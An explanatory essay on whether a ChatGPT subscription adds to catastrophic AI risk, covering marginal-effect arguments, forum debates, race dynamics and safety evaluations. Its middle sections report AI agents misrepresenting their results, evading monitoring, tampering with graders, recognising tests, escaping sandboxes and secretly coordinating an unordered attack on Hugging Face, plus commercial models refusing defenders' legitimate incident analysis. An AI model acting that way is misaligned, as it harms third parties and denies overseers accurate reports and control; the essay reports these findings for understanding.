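# Whether a large language model is dangerous in itself, and whether one subscription changes investment in frontier AI

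## The two questions behind a $20 subscription

ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan for OpenAI's chatbot, costs $20 a month. Most people who consider buying it weigh the price against the time it might save them. A smaller number also think AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or of humans permanently losing control of their future, and suspect that OpenAI is making that outcome more likely. Since early 2023, these people have argued about whether it is wrong to pay, mostly with each other on internet forums.

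Someone in that position might use the free version to draft reports at work, reach the usage limit halfway through a task, and see an offer to upgrade. She can afford the $240 a year. The hours she would save don't justify subscribing if her money helps cause a catastrophe. But if it changes nothing about what OpenAI builds, she would give up a useful tool by refusing, without protecting anyone.

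Brendan Long, writing on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, proposed a short test for her case. In his view it would be bad to use a technology if either of these were true:

1. Using it is itself an existential risk, that is, a threat to humanity's survival. His example was a ChatGPT that might kill everyone if he asked it the wrong question.
2. Using it adds to the resources that go into making the technology that powerful.

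Long did not think ChatGPT was dangerous in itself, and he thought the big AI companies could raise whatever they needed by selling stock, with or without his $20. He said he might change his mind if his own use led other people to start using the product, if he belonged to a coalition large enough for its boycott to matter, or if he were spending enough for OpenAI to notice.

In *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, MichaelDickens (2025) applies the same reasoning but reaches the opposite answer to the question about resources, arguing that a payment raises the company's revenue and that some of that revenue goes into building stronger AI. The disagreement is about how companies set their budgets, so two people can have it even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is.

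Long's answer about the danger of the product will also become outdated, because he was judging a chatbot. By June 2026 OpenAI was also offering agentic services, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). Anyone who uses his test has to apply it again to whatever model is currently on sale. The test considers only consequences, so it will not satisfy a person who thinks paying OpenAI is wrong whatever the effect.

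### What the money buys

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes text and code and, increasingly, takes actions such as running software or filling in a web form. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. A model is made up of a very long list of numbers, which the program uses to calculate which words are likely to come next in a text. It builds its answer by picking a word (or part of a word), adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

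Training sets the numbers. Software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters prefer, or solutions that pass an automatic check. All this takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the company pays for it before it can sell access to the model.

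The company runs the model each time a customer types a question. The model's numbers no longer change, and the chips use them to compute a reply. Each reply costs the company money for chips and electricity, so the cost of running the model grows with the number of customers and how much they ask. The cost of training is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million.

OpenAI had finished training the new model before the woman saw the upgrade offer, so her $20 cannot have paid for that training directly, though the investors who did pay for it presumably expected customers like her. Part of her money will go toward answering her questions. If her payment adds to the danger, it does so by helping to build a later model, either through the money left over or by making the company look like a better investment.

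Later models are also the ones that most worried people fear. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need considerable abilities, such as carrying out long plans against human resistance or giving a small group the means to kill millions. Each generation of models has been able to do more than the one before, so if a model lacks those abilities, that is only weak evidence that the model two generations later will lack them too.

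The other reason is that a more capable model might be harder to correct. When a present-day chatbot misbehaves, people can usually see that something went wrong, and the company can retrain or withdraw it. A system more capable than the people checking it might conceal a fault until they could no longer fix it. Researchers call the work of making AI do what its developers intend "alignment", and many of them doubt that it will be ready in time. If they are right, even research on a harmless model adds to the danger, because it leaves less time to prepare for a harmful one. The main reply is that people have found new models alarming before and then got used to them. That is a reason to be wary of alarm, but it is weak evidence about an ability that no model has yet had.

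### Free, subscribed and metered

Companies offer access to the same underlying models in several ways. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's free users could send 10 messages every five hours to the default model before dropping to a weaker one. A $20 subscriber could send up to 1,280 messages a day before dropping to the weaker model, and got extra features. OpenAI has since added plans above and below $20. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) describes a more expensive plan with unlimited access to the most powerful models, and *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) announces the extension of a cheaper plan, first offered in India, to all of OpenAI's markets.

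With pay-per-use access, the customer pays for the amount of text the model processes. The usual buyers are software developers, who connect their own programs to the model, but individuals can use it too. Some forum users who wanted to give OpenAI less money have pointed out that ordinary chatting costs far less this way than with a subscription. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AI services in general could move to metered billing.

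Only about 3% of American households paid for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America figures reported by Michigan Public, although many more people have accounts through an employer or university. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers.

The moral question may also apply to free users. OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to collect feedback for improving the system, and a large free audience may impress investors. Someone who switches from a subscription to the free version stops giving OpenAI money but still contributes in these other ways.

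### How the paid plan began

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. The following January, Fortune (2023) reported a $42-a-month plan and linked it to the high cost of running the software. The plan OpenAI launched on 1 February cost $20 a month and offered access at busy times, faster replies and early use of new features (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023).

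Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has since said that the subscription was a way to ration a service that too many people wanted at once. "We weren't even trying to make money," he told NPR in an interview that Michigan Public carried. In an interview with Lenny Rachitsky, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog in August 2025, Turley said that demand kept taking the product down, that he had "this kind of panic attack", and that he set the price with the help of a four-question Google Form he posted to Discord, a chat service. Other companies then copied the $20 price.

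The launch post partly supports Turley's account, since the first benefit it listed was access during peak hours. But it also said that subscriptions would help support free access for as many people as possible, which is a modest financial purpose. OpenAI probably wanted both to limit demand and to recover some of its costs, and Turley, looking back years later, remembers the first aim. His account is still evidence against the idea that OpenAI designed the subscription to pay for the next model. It does not show what subscriptions pay for now, and Turley himself says that the revenue, "a really nice side effect", has built a large business.

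### From forum threads to a mass campaign

The moral argument started within weeks of the launch. Jeffrey Ladish was one of the first to settle on a policy, in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023). He expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years, and decided to give $240 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which both work on AI risk. He thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but he did not recommend that the people most worried about AI stop paying. He thought it would be bad for the world if they gave up some of the best research tools available.

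The replies to him on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money) covered most of the positions people still hold. One commenter said the payment was likely to be very harmful in expectation unless the subscriber used the tool for alignment work, and that donations would not make up for it because the field lacked ideas and talent more than money. Another thought the effect was too small to be worth the stress of tracking it. In other threads that spring, people debated whether the whole community should boycott the product, but reached no agreement.

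The subject of the argument changed in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within days of each other. Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, and the two led its work on keeping future AI under control. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also wanted the company to put much more of its effort into "getting ready for the next generations of models", according to the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*.

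Forum members began to announce that they were cancelling their subscriptions. One had thought $20 a month was probably fine because people with similar fears and much better information were willing to work at OpenAI, but those people had now left. Another objected to contracts under which departing staff could lose their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. That writer did not expect a boycott to noticeably reduce OpenAI's revenue, but hoped it would discourage good researchers from joining. Several people moved their subscriptions to Anthropic, which they trusted more.

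These events were evidence about who would be in charge of the next models and how careful they would be, which is a good reason to change one's mind about OpenAI. They were not new evidence about how dangerous the chatbot was or how much one subscription affects a company's investment in AI, so they gave no reason to drop Long's argument that the money makes no difference.

The 2026 campaign, QuitGPT, was much larger and began for different reasons. In *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, NickLaing (2026) shared with effective altruists an appeal by the historian Rutger Bregman, which focused on a political donation by OpenAI's president, the company's military work and its spending against politicians who want to regulate AI. After a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had acted. Farrant (2026) explained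 in *Cancel ChatGPT* that this figure includes people who only shared the campaign's messages. Many participants were presumably angry about politics and had no view on human extinction. One commenter in NickLaing's thread moved $20 a month from ChatGPT to Claude, reasoning that the switch was most likely harmless and probably good. That may be right, but the money still goes to a company that trains the most capable models it can.

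### Four claims that tend to merge

A person who says that paying for ChatGPT is dangerous may mean that the current model is dangerous, that its successors will be, that one payment makes those successors arrive sooner, or that many payments do. People switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Researchers can test whether the present model is dangerous by trying to make it do harm and by watching what it does when nobody asks it to. Whatever they find, OpenAI will keep running the model for its other customers if one subscriber leaves. Bad test results would therefore be a strong reason to want the model withdrawn but a weaker reason to cancel, unless the subscriber's own use was the risky part.

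The successors can only be forecast, since they can't be tested yet, and the stakes are so large that they tend to overshadow the rest of the argument. A post from May 2024 granted that $20 a month had only a tiny chance of leading to unsafe AI, weighed that chance against the possible extinction of humanity, and concluded that paying OpenAI might be the worst thing that many people regularly do. Multiplying the probability by the harm is legitimate if both numbers are known, but the post had only the harm. The severity of a catastrophe doesn't show how much a payment changes its probability, and if the payment doesn't change it at all, the expected harm from paying is zero.

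Economists call that change a marginal effect, meaning the difference one more payment makes compared with the same world without it. It is easy to confuse with where the money went. Suppose a company will spend $10 billion on research next year whether or not a particular customer subscribes. Her $20 may end up in a researcher's salary, but its marginal effect on research is zero because the company would have found that $20 elsewhere. If the company instead puts half of its revenue into research, her marginal effect is $10 a month. Long's view is close to the first case, and MichaelDickens's is closer to the second. Arguments about the dangers of AI can't settle which of them is right.

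The effect of many payments need not equal the effect of one payment multiplied by the number of customers. Investors who saw a million cancellations in the subscriber figures might ask for better terms or invest less, but they would not notice a single cancellation. A boycott could therefore work even if a lone cancellation does nothing. Long's exceptions allow for this. For the woman with the upgrade offer, the answer may depend on whether her cancellation would lead anyone else to cancel.

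## How much of the danger lies in the model itself

A model already on sale could be dangerous in itself in three ways. It could give a malicious person the means to do great harm, for instance by helping with a biological weapon or a break-in at a power company. It could act harmfully without being asked. Or an ordinary conversation with it could cause a catastrophe, which is the danger in the first part of Brendan Long's test.

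Researchers distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries to get it done, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody asks. A model might be able to give a poisoner useful chemistry advice but never offer it unprompted, while a much weaker model might regularly delete its user's files. Testers measure capability by pushing the model as hard as possible towards a harmful result, and propensity by giving it an innocent job and watching what it does. The safety of ordinary conversations is easier to judge because people have already had so many of them.

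### Ordinary conversations and ordinary tasks

If each of OpenAI's 50 million or so subscribers has had only 20 conversations with ChatGPT, that makes a billion conversations, none of which caused a catastrophe. If an event has a chance p of happening on each of n independent tries, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a billion uneventful conversations suggest, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 3 in a billion per conversation. For someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, the yearly risk would be at most 3 in a million. The true figure is presumably far lower, since nobody has described how an ordinary request, such as one for a cover letter, could cause a catastrophe.

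Most of those conversations were with older models, so the bound is looser for a model released last month. There is also a selection problem, because nobody would be alive to count the conversations if one of them had killed everyone. But a chatbot that could do that by accident would probably have caused many smaller disasters first, and people would have noticed them.

A subscriber takes a different risk when she lets the model act as an agent, running software and changing files. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote code. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some added code to the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One deleted a test it had failed to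 convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated about 41% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4% (121 incidents) as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about sessions that went well, so the collection gives an idea of what goes wrong but can't show how often agents misbehave. An agent might destroy someone's work, which is a good reason to keep backups but is very far from a catastrophe.

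### The same tasks, different models

If an agent's behaviour depended only on its situation, different models would behave about equally badly in the same situation. The AI safety company Gray Swan has tested something close to this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on 1 December 2026 and includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, and the testers run every variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

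The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, and these are some of the results that it and Faisal give:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
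| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Since all the models faced the same scenarios, most of that difference must come from the models themselves. Even within a single company, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they work on it.

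The order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a rerun could easily change its distance from the OpenAI models. No plausible error would close the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control, which it counts as a catastrophic risk, although deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than human extinction. The reasoning is that an agent that uses forbidden means to reach a small goal may do the same for a large one once it is able to. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. This is some evidence for the link, but it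 doesn't establish how much danger a score of 4% indicates.

A low score for cheating also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Another Gray Swan test covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

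The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. This makes capability harder to measure, because a model that appears to have solved a hard problem may only have found a way around it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known case of agents acting harmfully without instructions happened in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks named ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. During the test, agents escaped the isolated computers they were running on and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

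OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

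Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the software they were told to break into had no usable flaw of the required kind. They soon found out how to work out the secret codes that would count as proof of success. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they spent days looking for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

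No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some joined even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began quickly took part. This is strong evidence of a harmful propensity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of it to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced that behaviour. Secret communication between agents also became more common over the course of a run. A model that learns such habits will keep them wherever it runs next.

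The setting also mattered a great deal. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do at their most capable. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the attack also used an unusually large amount of computation to reason, and they took on goals from one another. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks or closed the shared channel, the attack might well not have happened. The outside researchers couldn't check this by changing one condition at a time, because they couldn't run the main model themselves.

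METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had not intended to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop it from helping with hacking. METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this.

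A ChatGPT subscriber in July could not have set off this attack by asking for help with a spreadsheet, but she was paying for a model that was involved in it. OpenAI said that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and that the internal model was similar in scale to Sol. The company called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get".

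METR acknowledges a weakness in how it produced this account. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading. The main facts are probably correct, since OpenAI's own report agrees with them, but the explanation of what the agents under investigation were trying to do is less certain.

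### What a "low" risk rating means

Developers also publish their own judgments of how likely a model is to cause a disaster by its own actions. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In one test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer). Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released earlier in 2026.

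Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low" in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. It raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, explaining that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.2 kept the "low" rating even though it behaved far better in the sandbox than Mythos 5.

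This makes sense if a rating reflects how much the company knows as well as how the model behaves. After July, any developer had reason to doubt that its tests would catch everything. But then outsiders can't infer much from a one-step change. "Low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and that difference matters a great deal when the risk is a catastrophe.

Mythos 5.2 also said that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, so the 3.1% may understate what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic also sells the model and produced both the rating and the test, which is another reason to want evidence like Gray Swan's.

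### The case that danger depends on the setting

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. They were writing mainly about misuse. Suppose a criminal wants a convincing email to trick an office worker into opening a harmful attachment. The email may read just like ordinary business correspondence, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could prevent this only by making the model refuse to write business emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most of the protection against misuse has to come from outside the model, for example email filters.

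The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack fits their argument well. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the models refused. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and went through more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days. The commands were the same whether an attacker or a defender pasted them in, so the commercial models had no reliable way to tell the two apart.

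The argument works less well for propensity. The agents in July had no malicious user hiding the task's purpose. Their reasoning shows that at least some had enough information to recognise that the attack was wrong, but they went ahead. The spread from 0.8% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's test is also hard to explain if safety isn't a property of models at all. The essay's title therefore goes too far for agents in 2026, although its main point about misuse still holds.

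Anthropic's two strongest products illustrate how the danger depends on both the model and its setting. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those two fields can apply to use Mythos. The previous versions had the same arrangement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card, describes Fable as the same model with added classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous material in a conversation and can block it.

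A would-be attacker with a Fable account can therefore get less help than one who gained access to Mythos, even though both run on the same underlying model. But Anthropic needs these barriers only because of what that model can do. If the model contained no knowledge of viruses, Anthropic could sell it to everyone without them. The barriers also protect the public only as long as the company keeps control of the model. If someone stole the numbers that make up the model, they could run it without the classifiers.

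### Marginal risk

A model that gives an attacker real help may still add little to the danger if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for examining this. The paper is about models that anyone can download, but the method applies to other models too. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. She then estimates the risk that exists without the model, given search engines and other existing tools, and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, she looks for evidence that the model increases the risk and considers how easily society could defend itself against the increase. Finally, she states her assumptions and uncertainties.

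The quantity at the centre of this is a difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = P(harm with the model available) − P(harm without it)

If a certain kind of plot would succeed 1 time in 10,000 with a search engine and 3 times in 10,000 with a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is 2 in 10,000. A study that only shows a chatbot giving dangerous information measures neither probability. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed didn't establish how much risk the models added.

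The result depends heavily on what counts as already available. Suppose ten companies each release a slightly stronger model, one after another, and each release raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000. Each company can truthfully report a very small marginal risk compared with the previous model, even though the total has risen by 1 in 1,000. Comparing each model with a world that has only search engines would reveal the increase, but it would also attribute to the tenth company dangers that would exist without it. The comparison with the previous model is the right one for deciding whether a particular release makes a difference, while a government that wants to know how much danger AI has created altogether needs the comparison with search engines alone.

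### Biological and cyber misuse

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered both kinds of misuse. It found that AI systems could provide expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But the experts found it hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and doing laboratory work, still hold people back. They were more definite about cyberattacks. Criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI for them, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the flaws in real software.

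Models have become much better at hacking since then. Anthropic wrote in its system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that its models, without sufficient safeguards, can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. During the attack, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. A search engine can't do that, so the marginal risk over older tools is clearly real for cyberattacks. The marginal risk is harder to estimate for biology, where no comparable incident has occurred and an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

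The danger from products that people can buy depends a lot on how well the safeguards work. Gray Swan measures how often attackers who want help with weapons get past them in one attempt. For biological weapons the rate was 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon, and for chemical weapons it was 1.4% and 5.7%. These rates are low, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

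Skill seems to matter a great deal in breaking a model's safeguards. In November 2026 Gray Swan held a public competition to do this, with 4,508 participants and about 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 participants succeeded even once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Most people who might want to misuse a chatbot would presumably do worse than these volunteers, but the few who are good at it are the main concern. Even a successful attempt produces only an answer that the model should have withheld, and to do harm with it the attacker still needs the answer to be right and to have a use for it.

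These numbers support restricting who can use the strongest models for work on viruses or software flaws. They aren't evidence that a person who uses ChatGPT to draft reports creates this kind of danger, since she isn't trying to get around any restrictions.

### Existing models and their successors

The woman with the upgrade offer might accept every concern about current models and still question whether her $20 affects them. GPT-6.2 Astra is already finished, so her payment won't change its knowledge of biology, its tendency to cheat, or a criminal's access to it. She could add to the risk through her own use, such as by letting an agent work unsupervised on a hospital's computers, but she can avoid that on any plan.

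A model that OpenAI has not yet built is different, because customers, investors or lenders still have to pay for it. The evidence about current models helps show how bad it would be if she did help to pay. An internal model of roughly the same scale as a public one took part in a large attack that nobody had ordered, and a more capable successor with the same habits could do more damage. But Mythos 5.2 did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox test, which suggests that some of the habits can be trained away if competition leaves companies enough time.

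Her money may come too late to affect even "the next model". In May and June 2026, OpenAI was already training several research models that it didn't plan to release, and companies generally pay for chips and data centres well before a model goes on sale. A subscription that starts in December 2026 is therefore more likely to affect models two or three generations away, whose capabilities and propensities nobody has been able to test.

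## How a harmless product can still feed a dangerous race

A person could use ChatGPT for years to tidy up her reports without anything going wrong, and her subscription might still add to the danger through its effect on other companies. If the product sells well, rivals want a share of the market, so they spend more on their own models and release them sooner. A company that stops for another month of safety tests then risks losing customers to one that doesn't. This can happen even if nobody misuses the chatbot and it never malfunctions, because the danger lies in later models, which the companies build in more of a hurry.

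### Harm without an accident or misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that a technology can cause harm by changing the incentives of the people around it, which they called structural risk. At the time, most people who wrote about the dangers of AI divided them into accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, where someone uses it to do wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division covers only the last step before the harm.

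Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example was the European railways before the First World War. On one well-known account, the railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

The other example, closer to the AI industry, is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better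 software alone would not have removed the pressure to impress him and keep up with competitors.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. The comparison supports the case against paying by explaining how a harmless purchase could contribute to a catastrophe. But they also say that in many such situations, a change in one person's behavior wouldn't change the risk much. They had engineers and malicious users in mind, and a single customer has less influence than either. Structural risk is therefore a better argument for rules that bind every company than for cancelling a subscription.

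The term "structural" can also imply that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he reads it that way. The Uber case doesn't fit that reading, because particular engineers turned off a brake and could have refused, despite the real pressure on them.

### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

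The earliest and best-documented case of a chatbot's success changing a rival's behaviour is Google's response to ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a month The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had not released it widely. Google's executives had told staff that wrong answers would damage its reputation more than a small company's.

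In January 2023 the same newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year and, according to a presentation, would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups.

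Every step from a popular product to a less cautious rival appears in this episode. However, the caution that Google gave up mostly concerned embarrassing errors, such as a wrong fact about a telescope, which are far from catastrophic. Subscriptions didn't start the race, because OpenAI wasn't selling any yet. Google was reacting to the number of people using ChatGPT and to the threat to its search business. If popularity alone can start a race, free users contribute to it too.

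### OpenAI's "code red" and the releases of autumn 2026

Three years later, Google's progress alarmed OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews, and its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health.

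OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about four weeks after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the alert had helped but was not the reason for the release date. That is plausible, because training a large model takes longer than ten days. The projects Altman reportedly postponed were also commercial, so the memo is good evidence that a rival's success changes a company's priorities, but little evidence that this reduces safety work.

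By the autumn of 2026 the companies were overtaking one another within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considered slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this partly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals', because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Google's Neon model followed late that month and was well received. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was not, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, ended November roughly where it had been two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations.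 Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December.

A few months with a less popular model seem to have slowed growth considerably, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, which gives every company a reason to avoid falling behind. But a cluster of releases doesn't prove that each one sped up the next, because the companies had presumably planned most of them before they saw what their rivals had built.

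### A model of the race

Long before ChatGPT, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had worked out how much caution competitors would give up under this kind of pressure. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

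score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so it can gain speed by giving up safety. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome because their AI comes too late.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

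The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose that all of them have chosen safety s and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Three steps give the equilibrium:

1. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning itself is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ.
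2. The team would have won 1 time in n anyway. In those cases the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.
3. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

### Two teams, with numbers

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is no risk of disaster. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its chance of winning safely is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6%, up from 50%. The other team now has a reason to cut its own precautions, and so on.

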